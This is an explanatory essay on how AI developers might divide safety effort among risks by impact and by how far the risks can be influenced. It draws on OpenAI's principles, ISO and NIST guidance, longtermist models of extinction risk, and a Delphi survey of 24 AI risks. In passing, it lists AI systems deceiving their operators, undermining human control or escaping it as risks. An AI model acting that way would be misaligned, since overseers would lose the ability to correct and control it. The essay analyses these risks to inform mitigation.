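# Weighing AI risks by their impact and by how much they can be influenced today

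## The rule and the choice it addresses

Companies that build advanced AI systems must decide which of the systems' dangers to work on and how to divide one safety budget among them. These dangers have little in common. A swindler can use a chatbot to write convincing letters, and a system that operates a customer's computer can delete the wrong files. A more capable successor might help someone build a biological weapon, or escape human control altogether. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to compare 24 kinds of AI risk. An earlier review, led by one of the same researchers, had found that most of 1,725 documented risks fit into those 24 kinds.

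Mitigation is any action that lowers the probability or severity of a harm. Developers mitigate when they train a model to refuse certain requests, run a second program that screens its answers, or delay a release until testing is finished. These measures take safety effort, which includes staff time, computing power, money and delay. An engineer who spends a month building a scam filter cannot use that month to check whether the model deceives its operators, which may matter more.

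Computing power can be as contested as staff. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, once committed 20% of its computing power to a team working on the long-term risks of AI more capable than all of humanity. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team, the company never kept the promise. The team's two leaders left in 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. So the size of the safety budget is a separate decision, which a rule for dividing safety effort among risks does not settle.

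### OpenAI's statement of the rule

*How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI's statement of principles from the first week of March 2025, gives the company's rule for dividing effort among risks. OpenAI writes that it mitigates each risk "according to its impact and how much we can affect it today". The same sentence also commits the company to assessing current risks and anticipating future ones.

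The rule has two factors. Impact is the size of a risk before the mitigation under consideration. The other factor, called influence here, is how much a given actor can reduce the risk by working on it now. A company can have almost no effect this year on an enormous risk but be able to greatly reduce a small one with a week's work.

The sentence comes in the middle of the document, after an argument that AI advances step by step, so that developers can learn from each system in use, and then a list of three categories of failure. Five general principles follow it, such as stacking several defences so that harm occurs only if all of them fail.

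In OpenAI's list, human misuse means applying AI in ways that violate laws and democratic values. Examples include phishing, scams, surveillance, personalised propaganda, and malicious actors causing harm "at a new scale". Misaligned AI covers systems whose behaviour departs from human values, instructions, goals or intent, such as an AI that acts for its user with unintended bad consequences, or one that undermines human control. Societal disruption covers the effects of rapid change: social tension, inequality, shifts in dominant values, and the chance that authoritarian states pull ahead of democratic ones by using AI better.

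These categories sort risks by cause, not by size or timing. OpenAI says each kind of failure carries risks "that range from already present to speculative", and from harm to one person to an irrecoverable loss of human thriving. Misuse, for example, includes both today's phishing messages and a future biological attack. A developer therefore has to weigh particular risks within each category and then compare them across categories, rather than apply the rule to misuse as a whole.

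Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who thought the document very good for the most part, objected to the list. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), Mowshowitz argues that the definitions of misuse and misalignment overlap, so cases that belong to both may end up in neither. Mowshowitz also wants a separate category for a danger that can arise without misuse or misalignment. People and firms hand one task after another to AI because each handover brings a local benefit, and humans gradually lose control. A developer that works from a list will not score a risk that is missing from it, and so will put no effort into that risk, however large it is. Overlapping categories can also lead a developer to count the same harm twice. Saeri and colleagues remark that an AI that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in two of their 24 categories, and a developer might score it under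 both without noticing.

In this rule, "today" describes when the effort happens, and the harm could occur now or later. OpenAI writes elsewhere in the document that it wants to start mitigation early, even for risks that "aren't currently causing harm, and are far from deployment". A future risk, one that depends on capabilities or uses of AI that do not yet exist, can therefore receive a large share of today's effort if work done today would reduce it. A present risk, which existing systems already pose, receives little if nothing the developer can do would help.

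The rule's effect also depends on who "we" refers to. OpenAI concedes that many solutions to societal disruption will require "complex coordination and shared responsibility". One company presumably has much less influence on inequality than on how its own model answers a question about pathogens. Following the rule as written would then direct OpenAI's effort away from the disruption it expects its technology to cause, unless some other body takes up the work.

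The document gives little further guidance on applying the rule. It contains no formula for combining the two factors, no weights, and no example of an allocation. OpenAI also does not define "impact", which could mean the harm if the event happens or that harm discounted by its probability. On the first reading, an unlikely catastrophe would outrank everything else. For hard trade-offs between building more capable systems and mitigating their risks, OpenAI refers readers to its Preparedness Framework, a separate policy on severe harms. The company's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) arranges safeguards by stage of a model's life: sealed-off test environments during research, close monitoring while staff use the model internally, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. This arrangement does not by itself settle how much effort each safeguard deserves.

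### Older guidance from ISO and NIST

The problem predates OpenAI, and general guidance on managing risk is much older than ChatGPT. The best-known text is ISO 31000, a set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that any organisation can apply to any type of risk. ISO published the current edition, *Risk management*, in 2018, confirmed it in 2023, and has since marked it for revision.

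Three steps of its procedure matter here. An organisation first analyses each risk, considering factors such as how likely the event is, how large the consequences would be, and how well existing controls work. It then compares the result with criteria, set in advance, for how much and what type of risk it will accept. That comparison determines where it needs to act further, and it may decide to do nothing more. Where it does act, it chooses among treatments by weighing their benefits against their costs, effort and disadvantages, within the resources it has. It may also treat a risk by dropping the activity that creates it. If no treatment works well enough, the organisation records the risk and keeps it under review.

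ISO 31000 includes both likelihood and consequences in risk analysis, but it does not prescribe multiplying them, ranking risks by the product or budgeting in proportion to it. People sometimes credit the standard with a simpler rule. Saeri and colleagues, for example, write in their introduction that it advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and then allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. This misreading shows how easily people move from "take size into account" to "spend in proportion to size".

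The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that it is now revising. The opening chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023), defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. It warns that organisations which try to eliminate all risk waste scarce resources and make triage harder. The closest counterpart to OpenAI's rule is a single line in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023): organisations should prioritise the treatment of risks "based on impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods".

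NIST's three considerations correspond fairly well to OpenAI's two. NIST uses "impact" to mean the magnitude of harm if the event occurs, so impact and likelihood together give the size of the risk. "Available resources or methods" is related to influence but is a weaker idea, since an available method may still achieve very little. ISO's balancing of benefits against costs is closer to influence, but an organisation following ISO does this after it has decided which risks need action. OpenAI's rule makes the effectiveness of the work part of the earlier decision about which risks get effort at all.

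Both older texts also judge risks against a fixed level, which OpenAI's sentence does not. ISO has its criteria. NIST advises developers to safely halt development and deployment of a system that presents unacceptable risks, such as catastrophic ones, until they can manage them. NIST's companion Playbook also ties resources to such a level. According to *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a digest by the privacy organisation EPIC, the Playbook directs more oversight and mitigation to systems for which the organisation tolerates less risk. A developer that only weighs risks against one another can spend its budget perfectly and still be left with an intolerable residual risk, the expected harm remaining after mitigation.

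### Three readings of the rule

Impact is usually measured as expected harm, which is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by its severity, added up over all outcomes. For example, a hypothetical developer has five safety engineers and a year to work on two risks. Without further work, there is a 60% chance that criminals will use its model for a wave of scams costing $50 million, so the expected harm is $30 million. There is also a 2% chance that someone will use the model in a cyberattack costing $2 billion, so the expected harm is $40 million. By this measure the cyberattack is the larger risk, although it will probably never happen.

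Now suppose that the developer knows what its engineers could achieve. The first engineer on scams builds a filter that removes $20 million of expected harm. Each further engineer catches a few scams that the filter missed and removes another $1 million. On the cyberattack, the first engineer removes $5 million, and the next four remove $4 million, $3 million, $2 million and $2 million. Economists call the contribution of one more unit of effort its marginal effect. Influence in the exact sense is the marginal effect of a given actor's effort if made now, measured as the fall in expected harm. Both risks show diminishing returns, meaning that further effort achieves less than earlier effort, and the drop is abrupt for scams.

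One way to follow OpenAI's rule is to rank the risks. The developer scores each risk, starts with the highest and moves to the next only when it can do no more about the current one. A natural score is the expected harm multiplied by the share of it that the whole team could remove. Five engineers could remove 80% of the scam risk, or $24 million, and 40% of the attack risk, or $16 million, so all five work on scams. If the developer ranked by expected harm alone, the attack would rank first and all five would work on that instead.

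A team can also divide its effort in proportion to the scores. With scores of 24 and 16, three engineers would work on scams and two on the attack.

The remaining way is to assign the engineers one at a time, each where they would reduce harm the most. The first goes to scams, where they would reduce harm by $20 million, compared with $5 million for the attack. After that, an extra engineer on scams would reduce harm by only $1 million, so the other four go to the attack.

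| Reading of the rule | Engineers on scams | Engineers on the attack | Expected harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank the risks and staff the top one | 5 | 0 | $24 million |
| Divide effort in proportion to the score | 3 | 2 | $31 million |
| Place each engineer where the reduction is largest | 1 | 4 | $34 million |

The best allocation gives the top-ranked risk only one of the five engineers. The score misleads because its 80% is what five engineers would achieve together, and the first would achieve nearly all of that. A cruder method, dividing the engineers in proportion to expected harm alone, would put roughly two on scams and three on the attack. That would remove $33 million of harm, more than following the score would, but only because of the particular numbers here. If each added engineer achieved as much as the first, the best plan would be to put all five on the risk where an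 engineer achieves most, and ranking the risks by how much one engineer achieves would identify it.

OpenAI's wording is unclear about which of the three it means. "Each risk" is evidence against a strict ranking, under which some risks would get nothing. "According to" suggests proportion, as does a footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, where the company wants the most severe risks to "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude", though that phrase doesn't mention influence. But "how much we can affect it" makes most sense if it refers to what additional work would achieve, which fits the reading that allocates effort one unit at a time.

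If the goal is to reduce harm as much as the budget allows, only the unit-by-unit reading follows directly from it. The other two are shortcuts, but they are appealing because they require less knowledge. The hypothetical developer knew what its fourth engineer would accomplish against a cyberattack that may never happen. A real developer can make a rough guess at best, and may be somewhat confident only that one risk is bigger than another.

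## What makes one AI risk larger than another

As a formula, with p for the probability of each of a risk's n possible outcomes and s for its severity, the usual measure of impact is:

expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

A hypothetical AI model poses two risks. Each year, there is a 50% chance that a fault in its medical advice kills 20 people, and a 1-in-100,000 chance that someone uses it to start an epidemic that kills a million. Each risk amounts to ten expected deaths a year, so by this measure they are equally large.

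Over a century, the faulty advice would kill about 1,000 people, give or take a few hundred, while the epidemic would probably kill nobody, since there is a 99.9% chance that it would never happen. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) calls one risk more catastrophic than another if both have the same average death toll but its possible tolls are more spread out. By that definition the epidemic is the more catastrophic risk, and a developer that would rather accept the faulty advice is catastrophe averse.

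The formula does not support that preference. Stefánsson points out in *Catastrophic Risk* that for someone who maximises expected utility, a disaster matters only for what it contributes to the sum. But severity does not have to be measured by counting deaths. A developer can keep the formula and still rank the epidemic higher if it has grounds for thinking that a million deaths at once are more than a million times as bad as one.

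### Why a catastrophe might count for more

In an example discussed by Rheinberger and Treich, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares 200 certain deaths with a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Sunstein would remove the threat to the 200 million first. He thinks losing about two-thirds of the US population would be far more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200 people. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), which examines the safety case for a physics experiment, makes the weaker claim that N deaths are at least N times as bad for society as one. Expected deaths then give a minimum for the size of a risk. With six billion people alive in 2000, a 2-in-100-million chance of killing everyone came to 120 expected deaths. By this argument, the experiment was acceptable only if it would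 have been acceptable to kill 120 people for certain.

One reason severity can grow faster than the death toll is that survivors depend on each other. Stefánsson imagines a remote village with two doctors. In one case, exactly one of them will die. In the other, a coin toss decides whether both die or neither does. The expected number of deaths is one either way, but the village is sure to keep a doctor only in the first case. Correlated failures, which tend to happen together, can do the same damage on a larger scale. If a thousand hospitals use one AI model, a single fault can disable all of them on the same day, leaving none able to take in another's patients. A thousand unrelated systems with the same average failure rate would almost never all fail at once.

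Correlation can also reduce harm. Rheinberger and Treich quote the economist Thomas Schelling on a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of them defective. Each person's chance of survival is the same whether they fly together or separately, but if they all take one plane, there is almost no chance that some will be left to mourn the others. So correlation does not justify giving extra weight to large accidents in general. The developer has to ask what the people outside the accident would need from those inside it.

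A risk is also larger if nobody can undo the harm. Irreversible harm keeps adding up, so an estimate that covers only the first year will leave out most of it. It also takes away later choices, including those people would have made with better information. For example, a company that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that define the model, cannot recall them once others have copied them, while a company that runs the same model on its own servers can withdraw it when problems appear. Even if both releases had the same expected harm on today's evidence, the second would be preferable because the company could act on what it learned. Every death is irreversible for the person who dies, but humanity could recover from an epidemic that killed a million people, whereas it could not recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI.

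Public opinion is a poor argument for giving catastrophes extra weight. Most of the surveys in Rheinberger and Treich's review found the opposite preference. In 1984, Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce accidents with one death or accidents with 300. More than 70% chose the single deaths, even though reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%. Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground, and 67% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one, while 20% thought the single accident was worse. A study of nuclear accidents did find catastrophe aversion. All these choices were hypothetical, and most concerned fewer than 1,000 lives.

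This may be because people feel less for each additional victim as the numbers grow. If so, we can learn little from the surveys about how bad a million deaths would be. Some respondents had a better reason, however. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. An equal division gave everyone a 10% chance of dying. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners cut their risk to 5% and left the 50 southerners at 15%. Expected deaths were ten in both cases, but the equal division made very high and very low tolls slightly more likely. All but one respondent chose the equal division anyway, apparently because it was fair. A developer that cares only about avoiding the worst outcome could protect some users by leaving others exposed.

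### Harms in different units

The epidemic and the faulty advice were easy to compare because both cause deaths. Scams, by contrast, cost people money, a leak of private conversations violates privacy, and a flood of fabricated political news weakens democratic norms. To add or rank harms of such different kinds, a developer needs a common scale. Wolff describes how cost-benefit analysis uses money as that scale for safety measures. The analyst needs the cost of the measure, the number of lives it is expected to save, and a monetary value for preventing one death.

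The ranking of two risks can depend on the dollar value assigned to a death. The hypothetical scams in the previous section had an expected cost of $30 million. At $2 million per death, ten expected deaths count as $20 million, so the scams are the larger risk. At $10 million per death, the same deaths count as $100 million and are the larger risk. Choosing between these values is a moral judgment, so better forecasts of scams or deaths would not settle it.

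Other moral choices are harder to see. Using a single value per death treats a child and a ninety-year-old alike, while counting years of life favours the child. Adding up stolen dollars treats $1,000 from a pensioner's savings as equal to $1,000 from a bank. If the developer values privacy by what people would pay to protect it, rich people's privacy will count for more. The developer could avoid using money by asking people to trade one danger against another, as a study in the British report *Valuation of health and safety benefits* did. But that study concerned people's own safety, whereas damage to courts or elections falls on a whole society, and few citizens could say what their own share of it was worth. The same report describes "societal concerns", which regulators often invoke, as an important but "elusive and nebulous" concept.

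Some economists put even extinction on a monetary scale. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much consumption a benevolent planner would give up to avoid extinction by AI. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, followed by a 10% chance 50 years later if humanity survives, the planner would give up 93.9% of all consumption every year. Even for enormous wealth, the planner would accept a one-off extinction risk only if it were below 0.28%. These figures are less certain than their precision suggests, because they depend on how the planner compares being alive with being rich.

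A developer that sets no common scale for different harms still weighs them against each other when it assigns work. If it moves an engineer from work that would prevent 100,000 privacy breaches to work that would prevent one expected death, it has treated the death as at least as bad as the breaches. It can rank two risks without such a judgement only when one is worse on every measure of harm.

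### The argument that extinction comes first

On one view, the scale hardly matters, because extinction outweighs everything else on it. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone, and held that the second would be many times worse, since it would also prevent all later generations. The argument from there to a safety budget needs several premises:

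1. If humanity survives, an enormous number of people will live in the future.
2. Their lives will be good on the whole.
3. Future lives count about as much as present ones, and more good lives make the world better.
4. Work done now can lower the probability of extinction, and something else will not wipe humanity out soon afterwards.
5. The best choice is the one with the highest expected value, however small the probabilities.

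If a million billion people could live in the future, lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million would be worth a billion lives in expectation. David Bernard of the research group Rethink Priorities quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom as arguing that even the tiniest reduction of existential risk may be worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. Existential risk covers extinction and any permanent destruction of humanity's potential. A developer that accepted all five premises would spend nothing on preventing scams as long as it could still do anything to reduce the risk of extinction.

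The argument also depends on AI being a real threat to human existence. Many people who give priority to the far future regard AI as the leading existential risk of this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that doubts about the arguments that AI could cause human extinction therefore weaken the case for putting distant harms from AI ahead of immediate ones. Bernard splits a strong version of the case into 18 premises, among them that aligned AI will be able to remove the other existential risks and that it will stay aligned indefinitely. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all 18 were true would be below 2%. The premises are not in fact independent, and Bernard allows that the argument may not need all of them, but the calculation shows that a conclusion can be improbable even when each step toward it is plausible.

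If risks are weighed by expected value, a 2% chance is enough to act on when the stakes are large enough, and so is a chance of one in a trillion. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks a passer-by for their wallet and promises to save a vast number of lives by magic in return. However little the passer-by believes this, the stranger can name a number of lives so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it favours tiny probabilities of huge rewards in this way. A developer that followed such a rule would have to fund whichever team described the biggest disaster, as long as nobody could rule it out.

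One remedy is to ignore any probability below a fixed cutoff, as regulators often do. Stefánsson objects that each chemical in a set may pose a risk below the cutoff while the set as a whole poses a serious one. A developer that cleared each model release this way could likewise overlook a serious combined risk. Another remedy is to cap the value of any outcome, good or bad, so that the stranger cannot keep raising the offer. Refusing every small risk of disaster would not work, because it would rule out sensible choices such as crossing a road to pick up a $10 note.

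Many estimates of extinction risk from AI are far too high to raise the objection of fanaticism, which is that tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes shouldn't dominate decisions. But the argument depends on how much a particular developer's work would change the probability of extinction, and that change may be tiny even if the risk is large. The objection therefore applies more to claims about influence than to those about impact.

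The value of the far future is open to doubt as well. Bernard notes that it could contain vast numbers of suffering farm animals or exploited digital minds. On some views in population ethics, failing to create happy people harms nobody. Even someone who cares equally about all generations has a reason to discount later ones, because they may never exist. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) separates a person's yearly risk of dying individually, m, from the yearly risk that everyone dies together, M. A selfish person discounts the future at roughly m + M. Someone who cares about a whole family line discounts it at roughly m + M − b, where b is the birth rate, because births make up for individual deaths. In a stable population, b cancels m and only M remains, since no birth can make up for extinction.

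Growiec and Prettner conclude that a higher risk of extinction makes people less willing to invest in preventing it. But unlike other investments, prevention lowers M, which makes the whole future more valuable. To see how far these effects cancel, we have to work out what reducing the risk itself is worth.

### Thorstad's model

The philosopher David Thorstad did this in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), extending a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Let each century of human existence have the value v, and let the risk of extinction be r in every century. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is:

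v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only 4v. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and has no effect on later centuries. It raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Survival brings this century's value, v, and a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together make v/r. The gain is therefore:

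fr × v/r = fv

In this model, the gain from cutting a risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving a risk of 20% raises the value of the future from 4v to 4.5v, and halving a risk of 2% raises it from 49v to 49.5v. When the risk is high, there is more of it to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly.

Oddly, this means that under OpenAI's rule, the impact of this century's extinction risk does not depend on the size of the risk. Impact is the probability, r, times the loss, v/r, which is always v. Influence depends only on the fraction f. The size of one cause still matters relative to the others. If AI accounts for 5 percentage points of a total risk of 20%, removing that part this century is worth about a quarter of v. If the total is 10%, it is worth half of v. A higher estimate of the risk from nuclear war or pandemics therefore lowers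 the estimated value of work on AI.

More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk, but by less than one might expect. Thorstad's later paper, *High risk, low reward*, considers a future in which the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. With a risk of 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.5v instead of 0.1v. Without such growth, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century forever is worth five-ninths of v. When value grows, the level of risk matters again, but contrary to what most people expect, the same proportional cut is worth more when the risk is lower. It is worth a hundred times more at 0.2% than at 20%.

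Extinction is still a serious risk. A century of life for eight billion people is 800 billion years of life, so cutting the total risk by one part in 10,000 would save 80 million years. Few scam filters could do as much good. Thorstad disputes the claim that such work has astronomical value, but the paper accepts that some of it may be worth doing for the sake of people alive today alone. On this model, a developer has to compare extinction with other harms and ask what its work would achieve, because the size of the future is no longer enough to put extinction first.

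### The time of perils

The assumption that could restore an astronomical value is that risk will not stay constant. Following the astronomer Carl Sagan, Thorstad calls it the time of perils: risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. If the perilous period lasts N centuries and the later, safe future is worth S, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains:

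fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × S

The first part is never more than fv. The second is the increased chance of reaching safety times the value of being safe, and it can be very large. Thorstad's figures for a 10% cut in a risk of 20% show what it depends on:

| Risk per century after the perilous period | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
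| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

So the danger has to pass quickly and almost completely. If it is confined to this century, the second part of the gain becomes frS, which grows in proportion to r, so a bigger risk does deserve more work, as intuition suggests.

Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a drop in risk unconvincing. Settlements on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety. His model ties risk to consumption, but the most feared risks come from new technology, and countries tend to leave the cost of global safety to one another.

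In a footnote, the paper sets aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils. In the discussion under Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper, one reader objected that this possibility is the main reason people believe in a time of perils. Another replied that an AI which permanently halved a risk of 20% would raise the value of the future only from 4v to 9v. To do more, it would have to remove nearly all risk for good. Wei Dai, also commenting there, thought this fairly likely, because a civilisation that had already discovered every important technology could build defences against all known threats, and no new invention would surprise it.

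*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, questions the constant rate of risk. A yearly risk of 0.1%, the figure in the Stern Review on climate change, implies less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which the reply considers much too low. Nuclear war threatens humanity for as long as the weapons exist, but the arrival of superintelligent AI may be a danger that humanity faces only once. The reply puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%, which it calls a subjective judgement. If there is even a 5% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% after two perilous centuries, and it otherwise stays at 20%, the 10% cut is worth about 8v, some eighty times its value in the simple model.

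In a forum discussion, Thorstad conceded that on many assumptions even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version would be enough for astronomical value. The value if that version is true would have to be far more than the 160v in the table, which would take conditions such as a risk very close to zero or a future whose value keeps growing. Relying on such a small chance also brings back the problem of fanaticism, which someone who believes in a 5% chance can largely avoid.

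In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán calculated how much these assumptions matter by combining different paths for risk with different paths for the value of the future. An action that cuts extinction risk by one part in 10,000 for five years is worth about four hours of the present world's existence if risk and value both stay constant, but about 54,600 years if there is a time of perils and value grows with the cube of time. A developer cannot narrow that range by testing its models, because the difference comes entirely from beliefs about the distant future.

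## How the size of AI risks is estimated

A developer estimating AI risks over the next few years has only a little more to go on than beliefs about the distant future. There is no long record of AI disasters from which to calculate how often they happen, so most published estimates rest on expert judgement, either about a whole risk or about the separate steps that lead to the harm.

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

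The June 2026 survey by Saeri and colleagues compares an unusually wide range of risks. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times. Between rounds they read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. The survey included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds.

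The experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause in the five years to late 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. "Substantial" harm means 1 to 99 deaths or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm means up to a million deaths or $10 billion, and "catastrophic" harm means more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion. The scale also covers eight other areas, including privacy and democratic norms, where catastrophic harm could mean "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

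The business-as-usual scenario assumes that organisations and governments carry on as they do now and add no further mitigations specific to AI. In this scenario, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, had the highest average, at 21.5%. These capabilities could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Weapons and cyberattacks, meaning deliberate use of AI to attack others, came next at 21.0%. Both were among the five risks with the highest average severity, along with power centralisation (18.0% chance of catastrophe), competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states (16.6%), and false information (12.8%).

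These five have almost the same average severity, between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, although their chances of catastrophe differ a good deal. Averaging the levels treats every step on the scale as equal. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm (level 3) has the same average as one with an even chance of being negligible (level 1) or catastrophic (level 5). But the first would kill at most 99 people, while the second would kill at least 500,000 in expectation if its catastrophes are deadly ones. A developer therefore cannot work out expected harm from the average ratings.

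### The mitigation scenario

The experts also rated each risk under "pragmatic mitigations", a scenario in which organisations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to address it. The ratings fell for all 24 risks. The last column below gives each fall as a share of the original figure.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations | Share removed |
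|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

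The difference between the scenarios may reflect something other than tractability, which is how much of a problem a given increase in effort would solve. Readers could easily mistake one for the other in MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart of the results that joins each risk's two ratings with a line to illustrate "how interventions could shift risk levels". Saeri and colleagues are more careful in the paper. The largest falls were in risks that started high, and they offer three possible reasons. The experts may consider those risks easier to mitigate, mitigation may already be under way, or the ratings may have had more room to fall. The study's results are not enough to separate these explanations.

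Measuring tractability in percentage points can make larger risks look more tractable because they have further to fall. If the experts believed that mitigation would halve every risk, a 20% risk would fall by ten percentage points and a 10% risk by five, so the larger risk would look twice as tractable. Comparing the share of each risk that mitigation would remove avoids this distortion. By that measure, competitive dynamics stands out, because the experts expected mitigation to remove more than half of the risk.

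Even so, the shares are weak evidence of tractability, because the researchers did not specify the mitigation or its cost. They kept the description short to avoid anchoring people on a figure such as a percentage of GDP, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. Average severity also fell by a similar amount for every risk, between 0.36 and 0.53 of a level, which looks more like a general belief that mitigation helps than 24 separate judgements about what would work.

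The scenario also involves organisations and governments all acting at once. Together they might well slow a race between AI companies, but one company acting alone might only fall behind. A developer setting its budget needs to know what its own work would achieve.

### Who should act

The study's questions about responsibility come closer to this. On a five-point scale, the experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and rated governments, regulators and standards bodies about as highly. They held the public and users no more than moderately responsible, though they considered these groups the most vulnerable. One expert reasoned that developers decide a model's design and default settings, which directly shape what it produces.

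But "responsibility" combined an obligation to act, the ability to act, and a part in causing the harm. A developer could score 5 for inequality because its products cause it, even if the developer had no good way to reduce it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate who could act from who should. Some of the disagreement was also about values. More data would not settle whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for what its customers' AI systems do to each other, because that is partly a moral question.

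MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary for general readers, concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough. A developer that slows down for safety bears the competitive disadvantage alone, while everyone shares the benefit. The ratings are consistent with this argument but do not prove it, since the survey did not test how developers respond to competition.

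### How far to trust the percentages

The definition of catastrophe covers harms of very different sizes. At $10 million per death, a million deaths amount to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion. An expert who expects cybercrime to cost $100 billion and another who expects an engineered pandemic can therefore give the same answer. Saeri and colleagues suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test with six experts, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a separate level.

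The panel probably leaned towards concern. Its members were specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and some had nominated themselves. The researchers invited 826 people through their database and colleagues' referrals, and 163 of them completed the survey. Because experts rated severity only in their own fields, the figure for environmental harm comes from about 34 people who had chosen that subject, who may know it better than anyone else or may have chosen it because it worried them.

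The percentages are also averages over people who disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. If nine experts say 2% and a tenth says 80%, the average is 9.8%, which is not close to any of their estimates. The averages are imprecise too. The 95% interval is 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 8.9% to 18.1% for false information. These intervals overlap, so even the order of the leading risks is uncertain.

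A separate question, which let all the experts choose the three risks from the full list that concerned them most, gave a different ranking. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1%). Overreliance on AI came eighth, in the top third of the list, although it was twentieth by severity, near the bottom. The experts may have picked whatever was most in the news, or they may have cared about things that the severity scale leaves out.

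Adding the risks together would be a mistake, because one event can belong to several categories and a race between developers makes other failures more likely. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but that calculation assumes the risks are independent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer it.

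### Much lower numbers from forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments have produced far smaller estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews a 2022 tournament whose 169 participants included experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war, as well as superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on short-range predictions. According to Saeri and colleagues, the tournaments' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%. Their own estimate for dangerous capabilities, 21.5%, is about 60 times the top of that range.

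Definitions explain much of the gap. For example, a catastrophe meant 800 million deaths in the tournament, compared with one million in the Delphi study. Nobody knows how quickly the probability falls as the threshold rises, but a rough calculation shows the possible effect. Suppose the Delphi study's 21.5% referred only to deaths. If a threshold 100 times higher made the event ten times less likely, raising it from one million deaths to 800 million would cut the probability about 28-fold, to 0.8%. If the probability fell in proportion to the threshold, it would drop to 0.03%, well within the tournaments' range. The Delphi definition also counts financial losses and the collapse of democracy, so definitions could explain even more of the gap.

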